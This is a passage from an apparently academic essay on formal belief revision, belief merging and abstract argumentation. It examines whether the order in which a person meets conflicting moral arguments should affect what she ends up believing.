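- **Inclusion.** She believes nothing afterwards that does not follow from a together with her old beliefs.
- **Preservation.** If a is compatible with her old beliefs, she keeps all of them.

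When an input fits with what an agent already believes, she adds it and draws the consequences. The difficult cases are inputs that conflict with her beliefs.

### Success rules out commutativity

Success and consistency together are incompatible with commutativity. The proof takes two lines:

1. If she revises by p and then by not-p, success requires her to end up believing not-p. In the reverse order, it requires her to end up believing p.
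2. If both orders led to the same state, she would believe both p and not-p in that state, which consistency forbids.

The proof doesn't use rankings, so a richer epistemic state doesn't avoid its conclusion. It applies to any two inputs that contradict each other, as long as each is consistent on its own.

The rules for credences avoid this result in different ways. Bayes-factor inputs do not satisfy success. An argument with a factor of 4 for p raises a credence of 0.1 only to about 0.31, so a person can take full account of the argument and still think p is probably false. Strict conditioning makes the input certain, but it is undefined when a later input contradicts an earlier one, because the update would require dividing by zero.

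Hardly anyone wants to give up consistency, so a person who wants order independence has to give up success. Jin and Thielscher (2006), in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, trace success to the AGM founders' assumption that new evidence is more reliable than prior beliefs. That assumption is reasonable if the new evidence is a laboratory result and the prior belief was a guess, but much less so for two moral arguments that a person happens to meet in a certain order.

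Moral arguments seldom contradict each other outright, but the order in which they are met can still matter. It does in the three-argument example, where p and q conflict only once r arrives. To see how, we need to know what happens to the ranking.

### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

AGM settles what a person believes after one revision but not how she then ranks the less plausible worlds. It even allows what Jin and Thielscher call amnesic revision, in which she forgets all her earlier beliefs whenever an input contradicts them. If she accepts p and q in either order and then learns r, she ends up believing only r and what follows from it. This treats p and q equally, but she also forgets her views on lying, promises and everything else. The order still matters in other cases, since learning r, then p, then q leaves her with only q.

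In 1997 Darwiche and Pearl proposed four further postulates. In the table, a is the earlier input and b the later one. Given the AGM postulates, each condition on beliefs is equivalent to the condition on the ranking beside it. The ranking conditions apply to the step where she learns a.

| | What she believes | What happens to the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If b implies a, learning a before b makes no difference to her beliefs after b. | Worlds where a is true keep their order among themselves. |
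| C2 | If b contradicts a, learning a before b makes no difference to her beliefs after b. | Worlds where a is false keep their order among themselves. |
| C3 | If b alone would lead her to believe a, she also believes a after learning a and then b. | If a world where a is true was more plausible than one where a is false, it stays more plausible. |
| C4 | If b alone would not lead her to reject a, she does not reject a after learning a and then b. | If a world where a is true was at least as plausible as one where a is false, it stays at least as plausible. |

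According to Jin and Thielscher, C1 is almost universally accepted. Under C1, if someone learns that a patient is a child and then that the patient is four years old, the earlier report is redundant. In *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, Booth and Meyer (2006) explain C4 as the requirement that no input can defeat itself.

C2 is more controversial. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez object to it with the example of a circuit containing an adder and a multiplier. Someone who knows nothing about the circuit learns that both parts work. Then a colleague tells her that the adder is broken. This contradicts the earlier report, so by C2 she must believe exactly what she would have believed if she had heard only from the colleague. She has to give up her belief that the multiplier works, though nothing she has heard counts against it.

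Suppose a reader accepts the conjunction of a book's twenty conclusions about ethics as a single input and later learns that one of them is false. Under C2, her beliefs must then be the same as if she had never opened the book and had learned only that this one conclusion was false, so she loses more when the conjunction is longer.

Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann pointed out that C2 also conflicts with a common formulation of AGM, in which a person's current beliefs alone determine how she revises them. Suppose one sister believes q and the other rejects it. Both then accept the single input "p and q", which gives them the same beliefs about p and q. If they then learn that p is false, C2 requires each sister to believe what she would have believed had she learned only that. The first therefore believes q and the second rejects it, although both revised the same beliefs by the same input.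 The usual response is to revise epistemic states instead of lists of beliefs, so that the sisters can have the same beliefs but different rankings. But it is still odd that the second sister goes back to rejecting q when she has since learned only that p is false.

Jin and Thielscher defend C2 by replying that "both parts work" is meant to be one indivisible piece of information. If she had learned about the adder and the multiplier separately, a good rule would let her keep her belief about the multiplier. They also find the ranking condition for C2 as reasonable as the one for C1, because learning a gives no more reason to reorder the worlds where a is false than the worlds where a is true.

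The circuit suggests an answer. A world where only the adder is broken is closer to the original report than a world where both parts are broken, so the report is some reason to rank the first world higher, even if the report as a whole is false. If one accepts the defense, what a person ends up believing depends heavily on how she divides what she learns into inputs. A reader who takes in the book as a whole loses all twenty conclusions, while a reader who takes in the conclusions separately can lose just one.

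### Three ways to rerank the worlds

Many revision rules satisfy the Darwiche-Pearl postulates. *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Booth and Chandler, 2018) defines three well-known ones by how each changes the ranking.

- **Natural revision**, due to Craig Boutilier, moves the most plausible worlds where the input is true to the front and leaves the order of the others unchanged.
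- **Lexicographic revision**, due to Abhaya Nayak, moves every world where the input is true ahead of every world where it is false, and keeps the old order within each group.
- **Restrained revision**, due to Booth and Meyer, moves the same worlds to the front as natural revision does. Among the rest, it breaks ties in favor of worlds where the input is true.

Natural revision changes the ranking as little as the AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulates allow, and lexicographic revision changes it as much as they allow. As Booth and Meyer describe the difference, the Success postulate already implies that the most recent input is best, and lexicographic revision adds that more recent inputs are always better than less recent ones. Under natural revision, an input is safe only until the next one arrives, which can easily displace it.

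Darwiche and Pearl found a serious fault in natural revision. In their example, someone sees a strange animal that looks like a bird. When it comes closer, she sees that it is red. Then an expert examines it and concludes that it is not a bird. She should still believe that it is red, but under natural revision she loses that belief, because she learned the color while she thought the animal was a bird. Similarly, a person might accept a moral claim p, later become convinced that lying is always wrong, and then find a flaw that makes her reject p. Under natural revision, she also stops believing that lying is always wrong, even if she never connected the two subjects.

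To prevent this, Booth and Meyer and, independently, Jin and Thielscher proposed a further postulate. If a world where the input is true was at least as plausible as a world where it is false, the first world must become strictly more plausible than the second. Lexicographic and restrained revision satisfy this postulate, but natural revision does not. Restrained revision makes the fewest changes of any rule that satisfies this postulate together with C1, C2 and the AGM postulates.

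### The three arguments from a flat ranking

Suppose the reflector starts with no opinion about p (strangers' claims on us equal those of our family) or q (we owe our family more), so all four worlds are equally plausible. She then accepts p, q and r (p and q cannot both be true), in that order. The table lists the most plausible worlds first, and "=" marks a tie.

| She has learned | Lexicographic | Natural | Restrained |
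|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | All tied | All tied | All tied |
| p | Both = only p > only q = neither | Both = only p > only q = neither | Both = only p > only q = neither |
| p, then q | Both > only q > only p > neither | Both > only p > only q = neither | Both > only p > only q > neither |
| p, q, then r | Only q > only p > neither > both | Only p > both > only q = neither | Only p > both > only q > neither |

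With lexicographic revision she gives up p, the conclusion of the first argument she heard. When she accepts q, every world where q is true moves ahead of every world where it is false, so "only q" overtakes "only p". With natural revision she gives up q, the conclusion of the second argument. Accepting q moves only the "both" world to the front, so "only p" keeps the lead over "only q" that it gained when she accepted p. Restrained revision gives the same result as natural revision here. Hearing the arguments in the other order reverses the result under all three rules.

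The position of r matters too. Across all six orders, a lexicographic reviser gives up the claim she learned first, and someone who uses natural or restrained revision gives up the one she learned second. Nobody gives up the claim she learned last, because the success postulate requires accepting new information. So if r comes first, the lexicographic reviser believes p and q and rejects r. If r comes last, none of the rules lets a reviser consider whether the argument for r might be the weakest of the three. In the calculation with Bayes factors, all six orders gave the same credences.

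In a debate, one speaker argues for p, another then argues for q, and a moderator explains why p and q can't both be true. If the moderator speaks last, a lexicographic reviser sides with the second speaker and a natural reviser with the first. If the moderator speaks first, the lexicographic reviser agrees with both speakers and concludes that the moderator was wrong, while the natural reviser sides with the second speaker. An organizer who knows which rule the audience uses can therefore choose the winner by setting the order of speakers.

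### Hidden order dependence

After two arguments, their order has made no difference to what she believes. Under all three rules, both orders rank the "both" world alone first, so she accepts p and q whichever she heard first. The AGM postulates guarantee this, since p and q are compatible and she adds each to what she already believes. But the rankings behind her beliefs differ. A lexicographic reviser ranks "only q" second if she heard p first, and "only p" second if she heard q first. Ada and Ben, who had the same beliefs until they learned r, could have come to differ in this way.

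The difference can stay hidden for years. As long as each new input fits with what she believes, the lower ranks don't affect her beliefs, and she has no reason to suspect that the order mattered. When she accepts r and drops p, she will probably feel that she is responding to the argument for r, although the order of two conversations long before settled the choice between p and q.

We can detect the difference before r arrives by asking her what she would believe if p and q turned out to conflict. Her answer shows which of the two worlds she ranks higher, and comparing the answers of people who heard the arguments in different orders would show the effect of order.

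Booth and Chandler argue in *The Irreducibility of Iterated to Single Revision* that even two people with the same ranking of worlds can differ in how they should respond to a series of inputs. In their example, someone believes that neither Sam nor Pam will go to a party, because it is too far out of town. She then learns that Pam is going, and later that Sam is going. If she thinks that Sam and Pam have never met, she should conclude that both will be there, but if she is convinced that they avoid each other, she may reasonably conclude that Pam has changed her plans.

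Yet in both versions, learning any one further thing about who is going would lead her to the same beliefs. If she heard that one of them was going, she would still think the other was staying away because of the distance. Booth and Chandler conclude that a ranking leaves out which propositions she regards as evidence for or against others. If they are right, comparing two people's rankings after they have heard the arguments for p and q could also miss an effect of order that would show up only after two further inputs.

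### One input or two

The debate over C2 showed that it can matter whether a person receives several claims together or separately. This also matters when someone tries to change her mind. Booth and Meyer prove that under restrained revision, her present beliefs survive any series of inputs as long as no single input contradicts them. The same holds for natural revision. So if she starts with a flat ranking and accepts p, an opponent who argues for q and then for r cannot make her give up p, because each is compatible with p on its own. Adding more premises of this kind would not help.

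But if the opponent presents "q and r" as a single input, that input contradicts p. The success postulate requires her to accept it, so she must give up p. The opponent has said the same thing in both cases. With lexicographic revision she gives up p whether q and r come separately or together, but only because the opponent spoke after she had accepted p.

This makes it hard to apply any of these rules to real arguments. A typical moral argument has several premises, and a reader may accept them one by one or all at once when she reaches the conclusion. The theory doesn't specify whether each premise counts as a separate input or all of them together count as one, yet under natural and restrained revision that choice can determine what she ends up believing.

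### When should the latest argument win?

Writers on belief revision have used examples to try to decide between the rules. In Jin and Thielscher's example, Alice's parents taught her throughout her childhood that nobody who has told a lie is a good person. After a first date with Bob, she believes that he is good. Then a reliable friend tells her that Bob has lied. If she uses lexicographic revision, she must keep believing that Bob is good and give up what her parents taught her, however firmly she believed it. Jin and Thielscher think it is at least as reasonable for her to change her mind about Bob.

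Booth and Meyer describe a visitor to a wildlife park who sees a red animal in the distance. A local man tells her that since it is red, it must be a bird. The animal then comes closer, and she sees that it is not a bird. She should trust her own eyes and reject the man's claim, which is the result restrained revision gives. Under lexicographic revision, she would instead conclude that the animal is not red.

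An example from Darwiche and Pearl favors the opposite verdict. Someone believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder. She gets persuasive evidence that John did it, then persuasive evidence that Mary did. Darwiche and Pearl think she should conclude that both were involved. Lexicographic revision gives this result, but under restrained revision she concludes that John was not involved.

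In all three examples, as in the three-argument example, any two of the claims are compatible but all three together are not. In each case we can tell which claim to give up from how reliable we think the sources are, and the dates don't help. Suppose the visitor to the park had met the local man before she saw the animal, and he had told her that any red animal there is a bird. Restrained revision would then make her keep his generalization and conclude that the animal she saw was not red. The rule gives the right answer in Booth and Meyer's own version only because the least reliable claim happened to come second.

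There is a better case for favoring recent arguments when they answer earlier ones. Suppose someone has no opinion about p, and believes that insects don't feel pain whether or not p is true. An argument persuades her of p. Then she reads a reply to that argument and concludes that p is false. Finally, she learns that insects do feel pain. This has nothing to do with p, so she should go on rejecting p, as she does under lexicographic revision. Under natural revision, she suspends judgment about p. Under restrained revision, she goes back to believing p, as though she had never read the reply. Booth and Meyer prove that restrained revision always has this effect in cases of this form. They count it in the rule's favor that it preserves older information, but this looks more like a defect for someone reflecting on moral arguments.

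Still, she should favor the reply because of how it answers the argument, and it would be just as good a reply if she had read it first. But under all three rules, a reader who meets the reply before the argument ends up accepting the argument, because it came last. Favoring recent inputs is therefore a sensible shortcut for someone who reads a debate in the order it was written and can't remember afterwards which paper answered which. A reader who does remember can use that information instead.

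A person might also favor her recent views because her judgment has matured. This could justify giving some extra weight to arguments she accepted as an adult, but none of these rules gives weight in proportion to maturity. They depend on the order of inputs and ignore the time between them. An argument heard in the afternoon gets the same priority over one heard that morning as an argument heard at fifty gets over one heard at fifteen.

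Recent information also takes priority however many earlier arguments oppose it. Suppose she has met ten separate arguments for p over thirty years, and then hears one argument for q and one for r in an afternoon. A lexicographic reviser gives up p. Nine of the ten arguments make no difference, because the first already ranked the worlds where p is true above the others, and repeating that step leaves the ranking unchanged. Someone who thinks she has become wiser would want to know whether she is wiser by enough to outweigh ten arguments.

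In a public debate there is usually even less reason to favor the last speaker. If the speakers draw lots for the last slot, going last is no evidence that an argument is better, yet what a listener who uses lexicographic revision thinks she owes to strangers will depend on the draw.

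## Merging and simultaneous revision

A listener at that debate could take notes, wait until everyone has spoken, and then ask what the arguments support together. Belief merging is a formal version of this, which combines several pieces of information of equal standing into one consistent set of beliefs. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) reviews work on the subject and discusses its links with social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Merging usually combines information from different sources, but in moral reflection it would combine the arguments that one person has met.

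### The postulates

Konieczny and Pino Pérez had proposed nine postulates for merging in 2002. They allow for a constraint, which is a claim that the result must respect whatever the inputs are. Schwind and Konieczny (2020), in *Non-Prioritized Iterated Revision*, restate them. In words, the main ones are:

- **Constraint and consistency.** The result satisfies the constraint, and it is consistent if the constraint is.
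- **Agreement.** If all the inputs are compatible with each other and with the constraint, she accepts them all and adds nothing else.
- **Equivalence.** If two collections contain equivalent inputs, matched one to one, they give the same result.
- **Fairness.** When she merges two inputs that each satisfy the constraint, the result can't be compatible with one of them and incompatible with the other.
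- **Pooling.** If two collections give compatible results, merging everything in both gives the conjunction of those results.

The equivalence postulate makes merging independent of order, because the inputs in one order can be matched one to one with the same inputs in another. Merging also replaces the success postulate with fairness. Under success, a person given both p and not-p believes whichever came last, while under fairness she has no opinion about p.

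### Merging the three arguments

Many merging rules use a distance between possible worlds. The Hamming distance, for example, is the number of basic claims on which two worlds differ. A world's distance from an input is its distance from the nearest world where the input is true. The reasoner adds up each world's distances from all the inputs and believes whatever is true in every world with the smallest total.

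In the three-argument example, where r is the claim that p and q cannot both be true, the totals are as follows.

| World | Distance from p | Distance from q | Distance from r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only p | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only q | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Three worlds tie, so she believes only "p or q". The order of the arguments has no effect, but she has no settled view on p, q or r. If she is certain of r, she can treat it as a constraint instead of an input. That rules out the world where p and q are both true, so she believes that exactly one of them is true without knowing which.

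Bayes factors give the same tie. If each of the three arguments has a factor of 4, the relative weights of the worlds are 16, 16, 16 and 4. Each extra unit of distance divides a world's weight by 4.

Changing the merging rule would not help her choose between p and q. If she swaps p and q throughout, she gets the same three inputs in a different order. So any rule that ignores order and has no built-in preference between p and q must treat them alike. Lexicographic and natural revision could favor one over the other only because they used the dates of the inputs.

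A second, independent argument for p would break the tie. The totals would become 1, 1, 2 and 3, and she would believe p. Until then, "p or q" is little help if she has to decide this month how much to give to famine relief.

### Majority and arbitration

Adding up distances is a majority rule, so any input prevails if it occurs often enough. Arbitration rules are designed to reach a consensus instead. One such rule ranks worlds by their largest distance from any input and breaks ties by the next largest distance.

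Suppose two arguments each conclude that both animals and future people have moral claims on us, and a third concludes that neither does. The total distance from the three conclusions is 2 for the world where both groups have claims, 3 for each world where only one does, and 4 for the world where neither does. A majority rule minimizes the total distance, so it accepts the conclusion of the first two arguments. An arbitration rule minimizes the largest distance from any one conclusion. That distance is 1 for each world where only one group has claims and 2 for the other worlds, so the rule concludes that exactly one of the two groups has claims on us.

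No argument supported that conclusion. Such a compromise may suit people who have to agree on a policy, but it is a strange result for someone trying to find out what is true, an aim that majority rules fit better.

### Why small steps are not enough

A possible alternative to merging is to make each revision gentler. Improvement operators do this by raising the plausibility of an input without always making the reasoner believe it, though she will believe it if she receives it enough times in a row.

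Schwind and Konieczny test them against a commutativity postulate, which requires every ordering of the same inputs to lead to the same beliefs. The postulate constrains only beliefs, but it applies to sequences of every length. Two orders of the same inputs must therefore also lead to the same beliefs when the same further inputs follow, so the postulate rules out hidden differences like the one between Ada and Ben.

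The three improvement operators that Schwind and Konieczny consider all fail this test. Suppose someone with no opinion receives two inputs of p and one of not-p. If the order is p, p, not-p, the first input ranks p above not-p. The second changes nothing, because a ranking can show that p is higher but not by how much. The third makes them equal again, so she ends with no opinion. If the order is not-p, p, p, the first input ranks not-p higher, the second makes them equal, and the third ranks p higher, so she ends up believing p.

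Schwind and Konieczny also give an everyday example. Yuko asks her friends about two products. Agathe recommends one, Betty recommends the other, and Charlie and two more friends advise against both. If Yuko uses an operator called one-improvement and the replies arrive in that order, she decides that neither product is worth buying. If the three warnings arrive first, she decides that both products are worth buying.

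### Merging one input at a time

In Schwind and Konieczny's solution, the reasoner keeps a list of every input. When a new one arrives, the reasoner adds it and merges the whole list again with a majority rule. They prove that all such rules, which they call incremental merging operators, satisfy commutativity. These operators also satisfy all their postulates for improvement except, in most cases, the counterpart of C2.

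C2 is the postulate under which a reader had to give up all twenty of a book's conclusions when she learned that one was false. Schwind and Konieczny prove that only one incremental merging operator satisfies the merging counterpart of C2. That operator uses the drastic distance, which is 0 between a world and itself and 1 between any two different worlds.

The two distances give different results for the book. Suppose the reader receives all twenty conclusions as a single input, and then twice receives the input that the seventh is false. With the Hamming distance, the world where only the seventh is false has a total of 1 and every other world has at least 2, so she keeps the other nineteen. With the drastic distance, every world where the seventh is false has a total of 1, no matter how many other conclusions are false, so she gives up all twenty.

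The Hamming distance seems better here, and Schwind and Konieczny think C2 is too strong in general. But the Hamming distance depends on which claims count as basic. If she split the seventh conclusion into three basic claims, worlds where it was false could be further from the book's position than before. She would need a reason to divide morality into basic claims one way rather than another.

### A ranking is not enough

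A person who remembers only which worlds are more plausible than others cannot carry out incremental merging. Schwind and Konieczny prove a more general result about stable operators. An operator is stable if, once she has received an input often enough, further repetitions make no difference to what she would believe on finding out that it was false. No stable operator of the kind they study can be commutative if it works from a plausibility ranking alone. A counting argument shows why:

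1. There are only finitely many ways to rank a finite number of worlds. If she keeps receiving p, some ranking must eventually recur, and after that her rankings go round in a cycle. So there is a ranking that she returns to after more and more inputs of p, without limit.
2. From that ranking, some number of inputs of not-p will make her believe not-p. She has only the ranking to go on, so the same number is enough no matter how many times she received p.
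3. If order doesn't matter, she must have the same beliefs when the inputs of not-p come first. But then enough inputs of p will make her believe p, and more of them will not undo this. She would have to believe both p and not-p, which is inconsistent.

Yuko's case illustrates the second step. Suppose she hears from Agathe and Betty and then gets six warnings against both products. With any of the three improvement operators, two friends who then recommend both products are enough to change her mind, even after sixty warnings. If she merges with the drastic distance, she needs five such recommendations after six warnings and fifty-nine after sixty.

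Order independence therefore requires a longer memory than the revision rules in the previous section do. Even someone who never thinks in credences has to keep some record of how strongly her inputs support each view.

### Storing strengths

She does not always need the whole list. In ranking theory, introduced by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, a ranking function assigns each world a whole-number rank. The ranks record how far apart two worlds are in plausibility, as well as which is more plausible. After five inputs of p, the worlds where p is false have a rank of 5. One input of not-p lowers this to 4, so she still believes p. If she had received p only once, one input of not-p would have left her with no opinion.

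Schwind and Konieczny prove that a ranking function is enough for any distance-based incremental merging operator whose totals can be computed one input at a time. Sums of distances and sums of squared distances can both be computed this way. With sums of distances, the agent adds each world's distance from the new input to that world's current rank, then subtracts the smallest resulting rank from all of them, so that the best worlds return to 0.

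With the drastic distance, this means adding 1 to the rank of every world where the input is false. The shift is the same size whatever she believed before, as with a Bayes factor. She could instead set the final rank, for example by shifting all the worlds where the input is false by the same amount so that the best of them has rank 1. That corresponds to Jeffrey conditioning with a fixed final credence. The table applies both methods to the three arguments, starting with every world at 0.

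| Method and order | Both | Only p | Only q | Neither | She believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 1, any order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | p or q |
| Final rank of 1: p, q, r | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Exactly one of p and q |
| Final rank of 1: r, p, q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | q |
| Final rank of 1: r, q, p | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | p |

Fixed shifts give the same result in any order because addition is commutative. Delgrande and colleagues also combine ranking functions by adding them, and they point out that replacing each rank k with 2⁻ᵏ turns this addition into multiplication. This is close to the calculation with Bayes factors.

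Setting a final rank above 0 guarantees that she believes the newest input, so this rule cannot commute. With fixed shifts, she has to accept that a new argument may fail to persuade her. If she has met ten arguments for p, each with a shift of 1, then an eleventh argument, against p, only reduces her disbelief in not-p from 10 to 9. That is sensible if the ten are independent and all eleven are equally strong. But if the new argument is a convincing refutation of p, it should count for more than any one of the ten. The rule still commutes if she gives stronger arguments larger shifts, but she then has to decide how large each shift should be.

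### The weight of repetition

A majority rule gives an argument more weight each time it appears on the list. One might blame the choice of a majority rule for this, but the other postulates already make repetition matter:

1. By fairness and consistency, merging p with not-p gives a result that is compatible with both.
2. By agreement, merging p on its own gives p.
3. These two results are compatible, so by pooling, merging p, not-p and p again gives a result that implies p.

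She had no opinion after one input for p and one against it. A second input for p makes her believe p, even if she just heard the same lecture twice.

She cannot tell from a rank whether she has counted the same argument more than once, since a rank of 5 can come from five separate arguments or from one that she heard five times. She still needs a separate record of the arguments.

Some merging methods ignore repetition. Delgrande and colleagues describe one that finds every consistent subset of the inputs that would become inconsistent if any other input were added. The reasoner believes what follows from every one of these subsets. In the three-argument example they are {p, q}, {p, r} and {q, r}, and the result is again "p or q". Nine more copies of p would not change this, but neither would nine new, independent arguments for p, because the method uses only their conclusion.

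Delgrande and colleagues also describe a version that keeps only the largest consistent subsets, and this version does count copies. With ten inputs of p, the subset {q, r} is excluded and she believes p. She can choose whether her method counts repetition, but neither method identifies which inputs are really repeats.

### Reliability instead of recency

The merging described so far treats all inputs equally. Delgrande and colleagues propose prioritized merging, which sorts inputs into levels of reliability. In the version they develop in most detail, the reasoner merges the most reliable inputs first. She then merges each lower level in turn, using what she has already accepted as the constraint. Inputs at a lower level can add to her conclusions from higher levels but never overturn them.

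If she puts r on the top level and p and q together on the level below, she believes that exactly one of p and q is true. If she instead puts p above q, she believes p and rejects q. Neither result depends on when she heard the arguments.

Ordinary iterated revision is a special case in which each input has its own level and the newest has the highest. Delgrande and colleagues show that their postulates for prioritized merging imply C1, C3 and C4 in this case, but not C2. Adding C2 leaves only one rule, under which the agent goes through the inputs from most to least reliable, accepts each one that is consistent with what she has already accepted, and ignores the others completely.

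Prioritized merging can settle questions that equal merging leaves open, but it is rigid, because even a thousand arguments on one level can't outweigh a single one on the level above. Delgrande and colleagues suggest a softer version in which enough repetitions of a less reliable input would prevail, but they leave it for future research because it conflicts with their main postulate.

It is also unclear who should assign the levels. The listener who gets three messages about a party may know which of her friends tends to exaggerate. A moral argument has no comparable track record, because nobody can check its conclusion independently. She will probably judge its reliability partly by her other moral views, which can bring back the effect of order. Someone who has already accepted p may decide that intuitions about family loyalty are mostly bias and put q on a low level. If she had accepted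 q first, she might have distrusted abstract arguments about impartiality and put p on a low level. The levels would then depend on order, even though the merging itself would not. To prevent this, she would have to set the levels without relying on conclusions that depend on what she heard first.

### Revising by several arguments at once

Someone who wants to keep the success postulate can instead collect several arguments and revise by all of them at once. The arguments in the batch then have no order. James Delgrande and Yi Jin proposed postulates for this kind of revision in 2012. In *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation*, Chandler and Booth (2025) offer a method that satisfies the ones they find plausible.

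Right after the revision, the reasoner has the beliefs she would have had if she had revised by the conjunction of the whole batch. But her ranking may be different, and this matters for the circuit with the adder and the multiplier. Chandler and Booth's method has three steps:

1. Starting from the current ranking, she revises separately by each member of the batch. This gives her one new ranking per member.
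2. She combines these rankings. In the simplest version, she takes the most plausible worlds from every ranking and puts them together on the first level of a new one. She removes those worlds from all the rankings and repeats the process for the next level.
3. She revises the combined ranking by the conjunction of the batch, so that she believes every member.

Suppose she starts with no information about the circuit and learns, as a batch, that the adder works and that the multiplier works. One of the separate rankings treats the worlds where the adder works as most plausible, and the other does the same for the worlds where the multiplier works. The first level of the combined ranking therefore contains every world except the one where both parts are broken. The third step moves the world where both parts work to the front. If she then learns that the multiplier is broken, the most plausible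 remaining world is the one where the adder works, so she still believes the adder works. Had she revised by "both parts work" as a single claim, C2 would have made her give up that belief.

Chandler and Booth prove that their method has this advantage while keeping versions of all four Darwiche-Pearl postulates. Their version of C2 applies only when the later information contradicts every member of the batch. They also prove that if one world satisfies every member of the batch that a second world satisfies, revising by the batch never lowers the first relative to the second. These results don't show that only their rules satisfy the postulates.

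Chandler and Booth reject one of Delgrande and Jin's proposals, which says that when some members of a batch turn out to be false, the rest must be kept whenever they are logically compatible with that news. Delgrande and Jin appeal to the intuition that the remaining members should be kept "insofar as possible". Chandler and Booth reply that this should mean as far as the person's earlier beliefs about the evidence allow, not as far as logic allows. Suppose she learns in one batch that a circuit's adder and multiplier both work, but was already convinced that her friend Bill had built the circuit so that one works if and only if the other does. If she then learns that the multiplier is broken, she has good reason to doubt the adder too. Similarly, suppose she accepts in one batch that strangers and future people have strong claims on us, having long thought that the two views stand or fall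 together. If she then rejects one, she shouldn't automatically keep the other.

In the three-argument example, the method works well if she takes p and q as one batch and r later. Starting from a flat ranking, she ends up believing that exactly one of p and q is true, with no preference for the one she heard first or last. But she can't take all three as a single batch. Success would require her to believe p, q and r together, which is inconsistent.

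Order matters again between batches. If {p, q} comes before {r}, she believes r and gives up either p or q. If {r} comes first, she believes p and q and rejects r. The proof that success rules out commutativity applies to any two batches that are each consistent but contradict each other.

Her final beliefs therefore depend on how she divides the arguments into batches. Suppose she reviews her moral views at the end of each month. If she hears the argument for p in May and the arguments for q and r in June, she ends June believing q and rejecting p. If she hears the argument for q in May and the other two in June, she ends June believing p and rejecting q. She could avoid this by treating everything she has heard as one batch whenever a new argument arrives. But that batch may be inconsistent, as it is here, so she would have to drop the requirement that she accept every argument in it, and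 she would be merging again.

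## Evaluating all the moral arguments at once

The merging methods above combine the conclusions of arguments and ignore how the arguments bear on each other. If someone hears an argument that we owe our family more (q) and later reads a reply that undermines it, these methods cannot record the reply. Abstract argumentation records which arguments answer which, then determines which ones to accept.

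*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the theory. An argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a relation of attack between them. It can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow from each attacker to its target. The framework leaves out the content of the arguments and keeps only which arguments attack which.

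Dung's first example is a quarrel between a man and a woman whose countries are at war. He says her government is blocking negotiations by not recognizing his. She replies that his government does not recognize hers either. These two arguments attack each other. He then adds that hers is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognize it. This third argument attacks her reply, and she has no answer to it, so both of his arguments stand.

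### Which arguments survive

The theory rests on a few definitions.

- A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no member attacks any member, itself included.
- A set **defends** an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- A set is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A **preferred extension** is an admissible set that would stop being admissible if one added anything more to it.
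- A **stable extension** is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.
- The **grounded extension** is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

Every framework has one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, but it may have no stable extension. For example, the argument that nobody should trust any moral argument attacks itself and all the others if it counts as a moral argument. Unless another argument in the graph attacks it, there is no stable extension and the only admissible set is the empty one, so no argument can be accepted.

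For a finite number of arguments, this procedure finds the grounded extension:

1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers have all been rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

In the quarrel, step 1 accepts the charge of terrorism, step 2 rejects the reply about recognition, and step 3 accepts the original complaint.

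Dung sums up the principle behind the theory with the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". Having the last word, in Dung's sense, means having an argument that nobody has answered. The principle does not give priority to recent information, since the charge of terrorism would have had the same effect if the speaker had opened with it.

### The three arguments as a graph

Let P be the argument that strangers' claims equal those of our family, and Q the argument that we owe our family more. Before the reflector meets r, the claim that their conclusions p and q cannot both be true, the graph has no attack arrows between P and Q, and she accepts both. Once she treats r as settled, P and Q attack each other. Dung discusses a graph of the same shape, in which one argument concludes that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and the other that he is not a pacifist because he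 is a Republican.

Each argument now has an attacker, so step 1 accepts nothing and the grounded extension is empty. The two preferred extensions, {P} and {Q}, are also stable. A cautious reasoner who uses the grounded extension has no view about p or q, while someone who uses preferred extensions has two defensible positions.

If she doubts r as well, she needs a third argument, R, for r. Attacks hold between pairs of arguments, but P, Q and R conflict only when all three are taken together, so she has to combine them. P and R combine into an argument against q, which attacks Q and every combination that uses Q. The other two pairs work the same way. The grounded extension is still empty, but there are now three preferred extensions, built on P and Q, on P and R, and on Q and R. These match the three consistent subsets that one of the merging methods produced, and "p or q" again follows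 from each of them.

Suppose that Q relies on people's feeling that they owe their family more. Suppose also that there is an argument U, according to which this feeling comes from a bias that people would have whether or not the feeling was accurate. U attacks Q but gives no reason to believe p. We accept U in step 1, reject Q in step 2, and accept P in step 3, because Q was its only attacker. The table shows which arguments are in the grounded extension at each stage if she has treated r as settled from the start.

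| Order of arrival | After one argument | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, U | P | None | P and U |
| P, U, Q | P | P and U | P and U |
| Q, P, U | Q | None | P and U |
| Q, U, P | Q | U | P and U |
| U, P, Q | U | P and U | P and U |
| U, Q, P | U | U | P and U |

In the first row she accepts P, gives it up when she hears Q, and accepts it again when she hears U. Her views along the way depend on the order, but her final view does not.

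### Why the order drops out

*Disagree and Commit* (2025) calls a step a "normal expansion" if it adds arguments to a framework without removing any or changing the attacks among the old ones. Suppose a reflector takes only such steps and decides whether one argument attacks another by considering only those two arguments. She then finishes with the same graph, and therefore the same extensions, whatever order she meets the arguments in. Her epistemic state is the graph itself, so her updating is commutative in the strict sense defined at the start.

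She has to keep the arguments she rejects, or the order will matter again. Leaving P aside, suppose a further argument V refutes U. With Q, U and V all in the graph, she accepts V, rejects U and accepts Q. But suppose she forgets each argument as soon as she rejects it. If she hears Q, U and V in that order, she forgets Q when she hears U, and she can't recover it when she hears V. If she hears V, U and then Q, she ends up accepting Q.

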